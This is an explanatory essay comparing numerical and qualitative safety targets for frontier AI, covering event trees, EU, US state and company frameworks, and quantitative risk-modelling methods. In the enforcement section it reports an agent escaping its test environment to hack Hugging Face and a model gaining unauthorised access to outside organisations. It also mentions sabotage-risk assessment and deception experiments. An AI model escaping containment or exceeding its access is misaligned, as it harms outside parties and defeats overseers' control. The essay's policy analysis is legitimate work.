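# Qualitative and numerical safety targets when the probability of catastrophe cannot be estimated

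## Safety targets, and why some probabilities cannot be estimated

A safety target is the level of safety a system must reach before anyone may build, sell or operate it. Regulators have set such targets for power stations, aircraft, railways and medical devices for decades. Some targets are numerical. In civil aviation, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Others are qualitative, as when a nuclear regulator asks that a power station add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby.

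A numerical safety target is useful only if somebody can work out whether the system meets it, which is often difficult for rare catastrophes. A new reactor design, for example, has no history of meltdowns to count. The problem is worse for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Regulators now have to decide whether a company should estimate the probability of catastrophe before it releases a model, or whether a target in words would be better.

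### Risk, hazard and target

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording (European Commission, *Article 3*). The international standard ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including positive effects. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI because it focuses on harm to people.

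*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) says that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence" to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million both give an expected loss of $1,000, but a firm that can easily absorb a loss of $1 million may not survive a loss of $1 billion.

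They also distinguished risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. A model's capabilities are a source of risk, but whether harm follows also depends on who uses the model and what defences those users meet.

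A numerical safety target is a stated probability or frequency of harm that a system should not exceed. A qualitative safety target describes the required level of safety in words, by comparison with something else, or as a set of features and practices that must be present. Both differ from a probability estimate, which is a developer's or an expert's figure for how likely a harm is. A regulator may compare that estimate with a target.

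Targets also differ in how binding they are. Designers aim at a goal, and regulators weigh it along with everything else they know. A system that exceeds a limit is not allowed to operate. Both goals and limits can be stated in words or in numbers. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal, and a regulator could turn the same sentence into a limit by refusing a licence to any design that breaches it. British practice combines goals and limits. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe three regions of risk: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and a region in between where a risk is tolerable only on conditions. The scheme is best known from a 2001 document by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, which HSE (2025) is republishing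 without intending to change its principles.

Risks in the middle region must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

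Defence in depth requires several independent layers of protection, because any one of them may fail for reasons nobody foresaw. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, treats these layers as barriers between a nuclear plant and an accident.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators must produce one as a condition of their licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects it to connect claims to evidence through arguments.

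### What a rule can demand of a developer

People who argue about "requiring probability estimates" often have different rules in mind. A law can require a developer to estimate a probability, even if only its own engineers see the figure. It can also require the developer to disclose the estimate to a regulator or to the public. Or it can prohibit the release of a model if the estimate is too high. Each rule depends on the one before it, since a developer can't disclose an estimate it hasn't made and a regulator can't enforce a limit on a figure it hasn't seen, but a legislature can stop at any of the three.

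Touzet and colleagues sketch a scheme in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators check the result against a preset tolerance before certifying deployment. Such a scheme needs a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. AI companies have mostly written capability thresholds instead, levels of ability that trigger safeguards when a model reaches them, with no figure for how likely harm is.

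How good an estimate has to be depends on which of these demands it serves. Jackson and colleagues point out that enforcing a threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while deciding which safeguard to strengthen may need only a rough sense of direction. An estimate too weak to justify licensing a model could therefore still help in choosing which safeguard to strengthen.

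### How engineers build up a probability

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of an accident that nobody has seen. They break the accident into a chain of smaller events, give each event a probability, and combine the probabilities. One common tool is the event tree, which starts from a single mishap and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works.

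In a hypothetical nuclear plant, a coolant pipe breaks about once in a thousand years of operation. When it does, the backup cooling fails one time in a hundred. When both happen, the containment building fails to hold the radioactive material one time in ten.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Backup cooling works | 1/1,000 × 99/100 | 990 per million years |
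| Cooling fails, containment holds | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 | 9 per million years |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 1 per million years |

The plant therefore releases radioactive material about once in a million years, a rate too low to measure by observing the plant. The engineers needed data only on pipes, pumps and buildings, some of which could come from elsewhere. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, recalls that the designers of the first nuclear power plants drew on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines.

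Each figure after the first has to be conditional, meaning the probability of a failure given that the earlier ones have happened. Paté-Cornell stresses this because a single outside event, such as an earthquake or a flood, can damage several parts at once. Suppose that one pipe break in ten comes from an earthquake that also knocks out the backup cooling. The cooling then fails after about 11% of breaks instead of 1%, and the expected frequency of a release rises from one to about eleven per million years. The pipe and the containment are as reliable as before, so the whole increase comes from the link between the pipe break and the cooling failure, which an analyst could easily have missed.

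### A running example

Suppose an AI developer wants to release a new model that might enable a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage, the figure California's frontier AI law uses in defining catastrophic risk. Testers have made 10,000 independent attempts to get enough help from the model for such an attack, and all have failed. The developer expects a million comparable attempts a year after release.

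The event tree for this case is easy to draw, but its probabilities are hard to estimate. Somebody makes an attempt, the model gives enough help, and the attack goes ahead and causes more than $1 billion in losses. The developer has a forecast for the number of attempts. It also has tests of how often the model gives enough help, but even 10,000 tests in which the model never does so cannot rule out a rate that would matter at a million attempts a year. It has no comparable evidence for how often that help would lead to a billion-dollar loss.

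### Why an estimate may fail

The most familiar difficulty is the lack of a historical record. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against past floods. Jackson and colleagues observe that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because they have not happened and near misses are poorly documented, and that waiting for enough of them would defeat the purpose. Even ordinary records of cyberattacks help little, since the public databases of software vulnerabilities seldom note whether AI played a part. It is therefore hard to establish that an attack was "made possible by the model" after it happens, let alone before. Old records can also mislead. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) warns that too short a run of years may leave out typical accidents, and too long a run may include accidents that developed differently from the one in question.

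Engineers can measure the rate of a random failure, such as a pump bearing wearing out, by running many pumps. Some failures have no natural rate to measure because they come from a systematic fault, an error in design or specification that causes failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. If a control program closes the wrong valve each time two particular readings coincide, every copy will do the same, so three identical copies protect the plant no better than one. The probability of failure is then the probability of meeting the trigger. No one can work that out without knowing the trigger, and an engineer who knew it would have corrected the fault. Touzet and colleagues note that AI developers fit a model's internal values to data instead of designing its parts, so they lack a blueprint in which to look for such errors. In the running example, there may be a kind of request that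 the testers never tried and that works every time.

An intelligent adversary also makes these calculations unreliable. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who learns from a hundred failures before trying again. The attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, so an analyst who treats them like rolls of a die will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Unlike the 10,000 tests, a million real attempts would not be independent, because people can repeat and share whatever works. Defenders also learn, so an analyst may sometimes overestimate the risk instead, but any figure will become outdated.

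Some accident paths also cannot be given a probability because nobody has identified them. HSE distinguishes "uncertainty", where the analyst knows the relevant factors but not how likely the harm is, from "ignorance", where some of the factors are unknown. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk analysis, makes a similar distinction. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to, while the later term "radical uncertainty" covers events that people have not yet conceived. An event tree has no branch for events of this second kind, so participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought that many current methods for AI give, in effect, a lower bound on the risk.

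Kaplan and Garrick had already met this objection from critics of an early study of reactor accidents, and they conceded part of it. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability to assign it. They said there is always at least one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario of this kind has happened yet. They added that every alternative to building reactors has unlisted scenarios of its own. Both replies are fair, but the lack of past events is weak evidence for a new technology. Forty years of operation without such an event helps in estimating the probability of "other", but a model released last month has had little time for an unlisted scenario to occur.

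Finally, people may disagree about what counts as harm, which leaves no agreed event whose probability could be estimated. Some disagreements are about accounting, such as whether the $1 billion includes lost business or only repairs. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates for past incidents vary widely from source to source. Other disagreements are about how a harm could be measured at all. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project involving Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the puzzle that "risk" in the EU's AI Act implies measurement, yet the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which have no unit of measurement. Kaplan and Garrick's method allows an analyst to keep different kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, on separate scales. This avoids combining them into a misleading total, but someone still has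 to decide which scales to include.

### What "cannot be estimated" may mean

The word "probability" has two senses, and much of the disagreement about risks whose probability cannot be estimated comes from confusing them. One is an observed frequency, or how often something happened in repeated trials. The other is a degree of belief, a number for how confident a person is given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick used a lottery to connect the two. Someone draws a coupon blindfolded from a basket of mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence that the coupon's number will be 632 or lower. One can then use the same scale for a horse race that will be run only once.

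Paté-Cornell uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is known to be fair, only the result of the next throw is uncertain. If it may be loaded, the odds are uncertain too, and counting past throws of other dice will not remove that uncertainty. A degree of belief can reflect both kinds, and a careful analyst revises it as evidence comes in.

Someone who says that a probability cannot be estimated may mean that no frequency exists. This is true of the feared attack in the running example and of most catastrophes. Kaplan and Garrick did not see this as an obstacle, since in their view a shortage of data is exactly when one has to rely on degrees of belief. But the lack of a frequency does rule out false precision, which is giving a figure that suggests more knowledge than the evidence supports.

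The complaint may instead be that the range is too wide to guide a decision. Suppose the target is one catastrophe in 10,000 years and the developer's honest range runs from one in ten years to one in ten million. The developer has made an estimate, but the regulator can't use it to decide whether the system meets the target, because the range extends to both sides of the target. A wide range can still guide a decision if all of it is on the safe side, as with a thousandfold range from one in 100,000 years to one in 100 million.

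Experts may also disagree about the probability. If one specialist puts the yearly chance at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, the average is about one in 200, a figure neither believes. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists, can at least show why they differ. Paté-Cornell suggests weighting their opinions by credibility or, sometimes better, having them meet to compare their sources and reasoning. Where no test can settle which of two models of an accident is right, HSE holds that confidence must depend on how the experts were chosen and how their biases were handled.

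HSE also has a policy for risks that are too uncertain to assess in the ordinary way. If there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote, its officials construct a credible bad scenario and regulate as though it were true. For example, they treat a chemical that may cause cancer as one that does, and control it strictly. In the running example, this would mean assuming that some attempt will get enough help from the model, and asking what would then keep the damage below $1 billion.

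## What frontier AI rules and company frameworks ask for

None of the frontier AI rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Only the EU's rules call for an estimate of that probability, and a developer may give it in words. The three state laws do contain numbers, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but these define how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. The leading AI companies' own frameworks state no maximum probability either.

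### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to these models' capabilities. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reproduces the Code's part on systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

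The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reports 29 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Most of the 29 will never have to apply the safety chapter, because its drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about five to fifteen companies.

A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm. It then models each risk, using the scenarios, tests of the model and outside information such as incident records and expert interviews. Measure 3.3 lets the signatory choose the modelling method, as long as it is at least "state-of-the-art". An event tree like the one in the running example would be a natural choice.

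Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. The Code's examples include a single score such as "moderate", a pairing of "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. The developer in the running example could therefore report that a billion-dollar cyberattack is unlikely but would have a high impact. This format would be acceptable, although readers could not tell whether "unlikely" meant one chance in ten a year or one in ten thousand.

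This requirement could become stricter without any change to the text, because signatories must also use state-of-the-art methods of estimation. If numerical estimates became normal among leading developers, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, could argue that a verbal score is no longer enough. A company could reply that the Code lists verbal scores among its examples.

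Under the Code, signatories compare their estimates mainly with capability thresholds. Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. For cyberattacks, a signatory might set one tier at helping a novice write malicious software and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network unaided. Signatories may also include risk estimates in a tier's definition, but this is optional.

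However, they must take their risk analysis into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that did not reveal a model's full abilities, past errors in similar assessments, and safeguards that users bypass.

A signatory to the Code may proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code therefore imposes a limit and not just a goal, but each company defines that limit itself. The company gives the AI Office its unredacted framework and, before release, a report that explains why it judged the risks acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

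The framework must also contain a forecast. For each risk that has tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. It may give a range of dates, such as March to October 2027, or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. The forecast covers when a model will have a given ability and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to be harmed. It is much easier to check than an estimate of harm, though, because the AI Office can see within a few years whether it was right.

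The Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that gaps in the evidence are no reason to delay protection, for risks that nobody can yet assess completely. In practice, this means only that companies should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. HSE goes further, with a policy of regulating as though a credible bad scenario were true.

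### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on advanced models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, examine a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and seek to have a model restricted or recalled. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical talks with companies as its first tool and says it may use its formal powers if talks are not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

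The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked companies whose models pose systemic risk additional questions about their duties regarding that risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), but she did not mention probability estimates.

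Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are an early test of these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin adds that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover incidents during testing. No public decision has yet settled whether they are right, or whether "unlikely" alone is an adequate estimate under Measure 3.4.

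### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place their heaviest duties on companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws.

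According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the state's wording defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two phrases and the same figure of more than 50 people.

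The definition therefore gives figures for severity but covers likelihood only with the words "foreseeable" and "material". Suppose a developer's staff believe there is one chance in a thousand each year that their model will contribute to a disaster on this scale. They have foreseen the risk, but whether it is material is a matter of judgment, and two lawyers could both read the law correctly and still disagree.

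The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53* that New York's bill originally required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's material risk. A one-in-a-thousand risk may well be material, but few people would call its outcome probable. New York's amended version uses California's wording.

California's definition also covers only certain kinds of conduct by a model. The Future of Privacy Forum lists these as expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escape from the control of the developer or user. In the running example, an attack that the model runs largely on its own would meet the definition, but one that a criminal carries out personally on the model's advice may not, however large the damage.

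These laws mainly require disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk from internal use of their models, according to a digest of the bill from CalMatters. Illinois will require developers to disclose summaries of their assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. None of the three laws requires an assessment to include a probability, so a developer could describe its tests, report that the model failed them all, and conclude that the risk is not material.

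Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

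### Federal commitments and Anthropic's draft bill

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), relies largely on companies to police themselves.

Anthropic has proposed a stronger measure in a draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot, the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's controls.

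Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators if this did not affect their independence. An evaluator who found a danger of this kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The Commerce Department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

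This is the only one of these instruments that takes the final decision away from the developer before release, but it gives the judge no figure for likelihood. Read literally, a model "could" cause $1 billion in damage if there is any chance that it will, and a judge who applied that reading could block nearly every advanced model. To avoid that result, a judge would have to decide in each case how likely the damage must be to justify blocking the model.

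### What companies have written for themselves

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The best known rely on capability thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorted dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. It was meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That year's version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "Critical Capability Levels" for several kinds of risk. None of the three stated what probability of catastrophe would lead the company to hold a model back.

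Companies have also expressed their conclusions in words. In a 2025 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage human efforts, Anthropic judged the risk that such sabotage would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". Readers can't compare that judgment with a target.

| Instrument | Is severity numbered? | Is probability numbered? | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable? |
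|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Optional | Optional | The developer, which must justify its judgment to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | No | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No | The developer, with independent audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Yes | No | A federal judge |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2025 versions | Sometimes | No | The company |

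In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

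Risk analysis and evaluation was the weakest area by that last measure, where the best practices combined would have earned only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it will accept. The grading scheme calls for a tolerance stated as a risk threshold, but the frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that an outsider could measure.

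In the scheme behind these grades, the tolerance comes first and other thresholds follow from it. A company chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they block. Once a model crosses the danger threshold, the safeguards must meet their standard, and the company must use risk modelling to show that meeting it keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance.

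Suppose the developer in the running example will tolerate a 1% chance a year of a billion-dollar attack, and that one in every thousand cases of sufficient help leads to such an attack. The model may then give sufficient help about ten times a year. If there are a million attempts a year, the standard for the safeguards is about one failure in 100,000 attempts. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the developer has no good evidence for a better one. If the true figure were one in ten, safeguards that exactly met the standard would allow about one such attack a year.

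A company can avoid this difficulty by setting its capability thresholds and safeguards without deriving them from a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues object that the company then still sets an acceptable level of risk through its choice of safeguards, without disclosing it. Outsiders also find it harder to notice if the company later relaxes its standards.

Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. If one company releases a dangerous model, the next can say that its own model adds little to the danger. In July 2026, the EU's AI Office told the Code's signatories that clauses of this kind were only for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

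The grades depend partly on the benchmark. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, was also the lead author of the scheme they used, and a company that rejects numerical tolerances on principle is likely to lose marks under it. The graders looked for commitments in published documents but did not judge how good those commitments were, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude from a literature review that emerging practice in frontier AI is often out of line with established risk management, though the two papers share an author, Henry Papadatos. The low marks on risk tolerance reflect more than a preference for numbers, since the graders also found that thresholds often lacked measurable conditions stated in words.

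## The case for requiring probability estimates

Some researchers think that AI developers should put a number on the risk, not just describe it with a phrase such as "very low". They include SaferAI's researchers and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The 2026 workshop paper led by Krystal Jackson takes the same position. The field is small, so agreement between these groups is not independent support. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray, for example, co-wrote the workshop paper.

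Supporters of requiring probability estimates argue that a developer that releases a model has already judged the risk to be low enough. If it states that judgment as a number, other people can challenge it, and if it builds the number up from smaller steps, they can also see which step matters most. Numbers also let outsiders compare companies and years, and help the public decide how much risk is acceptable. They also argue that a shortage of data is no reason to wait, because other industries made estimates before they had much data.

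### The Compton constant

Tegmark makes the simplest demand. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three of his students defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. The name comes from a story, which they call apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a Guardian report, gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of about 90, and a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which to trust.

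Tegmark wants companies to do a similar calculation before they build such a system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that having several companies use an agreed method will create political pressure for safety measures.

The constant covers a single occasion on which people rely on weaker AI systems to supervise a stronger one. If the chance of losing control is 1% each time, the chance of keeping control through 100 independent occasions is only about 37%. A developer therefore has to say how large the risk is and how often it will take that risk. Tegmark and his students also concede that their experiments were simplified, partly because they prompted models to deceive instead of studying deception that arose on its own.

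### What a release implies

Suppose a release is worth $50 million a year to society, and the only danger is a cyberattack costing $1 billion. If only expected costs matter, the release makes sense when the yearly chance of the attack is below 5%. A developer that goes ahead is acting as though the chance is below 5%, even if no one has written down an estimate.

Whoever writes a safety checklist has to decide which checks are enough, even if the people who follow it can often act safely without estimating anything. This applies to a pilot's checklist and to a fixed set of tests that a developer could use to decide whether to release a model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capability thresholds measure only a source of risk.

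This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that a developer needs a precise estimate. A developer could be confident that the chance is below 5% without knowing whether it is 1% or 0.001%. A release implies only that the risk is below some ceiling, so the argument supports making developers defend that ceiling.

### Why numbers are easier to challenge

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined the thresholds that AI companies had published for cyberattacks. Many relied on words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without defining them, which would let a company move its threshold as its models improved. An early OpenAI framework had suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed this figure without a known explanation. The figure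 measured ability rather than probability, but outsiders could see that it had been removed.

Murray and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts. A developer that predicts ten times more damage has to explain why if losses stay flat, whereas almost any outcome fits a prediction of "significantly" more damage. To test whether a specialist would notice bad figures, they also falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three false figures. The test had only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine figures were right, but it does show that a specialist can find fault with such numbers.

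However, a numerical estimate of the probability of a rare catastrophe is almost as hard to disprove as a word like "unlikely". Suppose a developer puts the chance at one in a thousand a year when it is really one in fifty. There is still an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the developer will appear to have been right.

Advocates can reply that the smaller claims behind the estimate are easier to check. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI models can solve nearly all of BountyBench, a set of hacking tasks, mid-level groups will launch substantially more ransomware attacks in which they lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. The rise should be large enough for security firms to notice. Murray and colleagues admit that it would be hard to prove the cause, because AI abilities and attack patterns are changing at the same time. Still, researchers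 could find an error in the figure for one step within a few years, which might not be possible for the estimate of the catastrophe itself.

### Scenario-based estimation

The first step in SaferAI's method is to choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack, such as a criminal group using ransomware against a small company. Murray and colleagues keep a small set of the 560 combinations their lists allow, favouring attacks that are plausible, have happened often or would benefit most from AI.

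They describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these for attackers who don't use AI, relying on past incidents where possible. This baseline lets them separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would have happened anyway.

Analysts next turn benchmark results into probabilities. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each, they ask experts to imagine a model that reliably solves tasks up to that level but usually fails harder ones, and to estimate how likely the attackers would be to complete a given step with its help. An expert might say 35% for a model that can solve tasks of medium difficulty and 60% for one that can solve the hardest. When a new model comes out, analysts find the hardest task it can reliably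 solve and use the corresponding probability, interpolating where necessary.

The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The process can take a month of part-time work for a single scenario, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of the experts. Jackson and colleagues warn in a workshop paper that this is circular, because the estimates come from the kind of system whose risk is in question.

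A hypothetical ransomware scenario shows how the figures combine:

| | Without AI | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of entering the network | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 40% | 40% |
| Expected successful attacks each year | 6 | 20 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
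| Expected damage each year | $12 million | $40 million |

In the table, the model adds $28 million a year in expected damage because attackers try twice as often and get into the network more easily.

A single figure doesn't show how unsure an expert is, so the analysts turn each answer into a distribution, a curve showing how likely different values are. They then run thousands of rounds of a Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, a computer draws one value from each of a single expert's curves and calculates the damage. Using one expert per round avoids mixing different people's assumptions. If 1,000 of 10,000 rounds give more than $100 million, the analysts can say they are 90% confident that expected yearly damage is no higher than that.

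This procedure accounts for uncertainty about the average damage but not for variation in damage between attacks. Murray and colleagues concede that it probably underestimates the risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately. The billion-dollar attack in the running example is one of these events, so the basic method is least reliable for the kind of attack that a regulator worried about catastrophe most needs to assess.

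### Bayesian networks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, a method that places less emphasis on individual attacks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. Each node has a set of possible states, and the probability of each state depends on any nodes that point to it. Analysts choose the nodes and arrows, estimate starting probabilities from past data, tests and expert opinion, and update them as evidence arrives.

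Their example is phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. They cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on targeted messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can write messages as persuasive as the AI system's. The chance that a recipient clicks is then 0.3 × 54% + 0.7 × 12%, or about 25%.

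Testers then find that the model passes a persuasion test. The analyst believes that 90% of models with this ability would pass, and 20% of those without it. The probability that the model has the ability therefore rises from 30% to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66%. With this new value in the network, the chance of a click rises to about 40%.

An analyst can add expert opinion to the network as though it were a small amount of data. If an expert estimates 30% without much confidence, the analyst might count that as three successes in ten cases. If 25 of the next 50 real cases are successes, the total becomes 28 out of 60, or 47%, which is already much closer to the 50% observed in the real cases than to the expert's 30%.

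The final node might give the probability that the risk is "low", "high" or "intolerable". Analysts can also work backwards by assuming that the risk has become intolerable and calculating which causes are then most likely. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks to combine the steps of its scenarios. The main difference is that SaferAI traces particular attacks through to their financial cost, while Jackson, Raman and colleagues model the wider conditions that would push the risk past a threshold.

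In the cyber paper, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they have built only small "toy" networks and that there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. In the phishing example, the updated estimate depends on the 90% and 20% figures, but there is no agreed way to arrive at them. Larger networks are also harder to build, because a node with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 separate probabilities. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

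### Finding the step that matters

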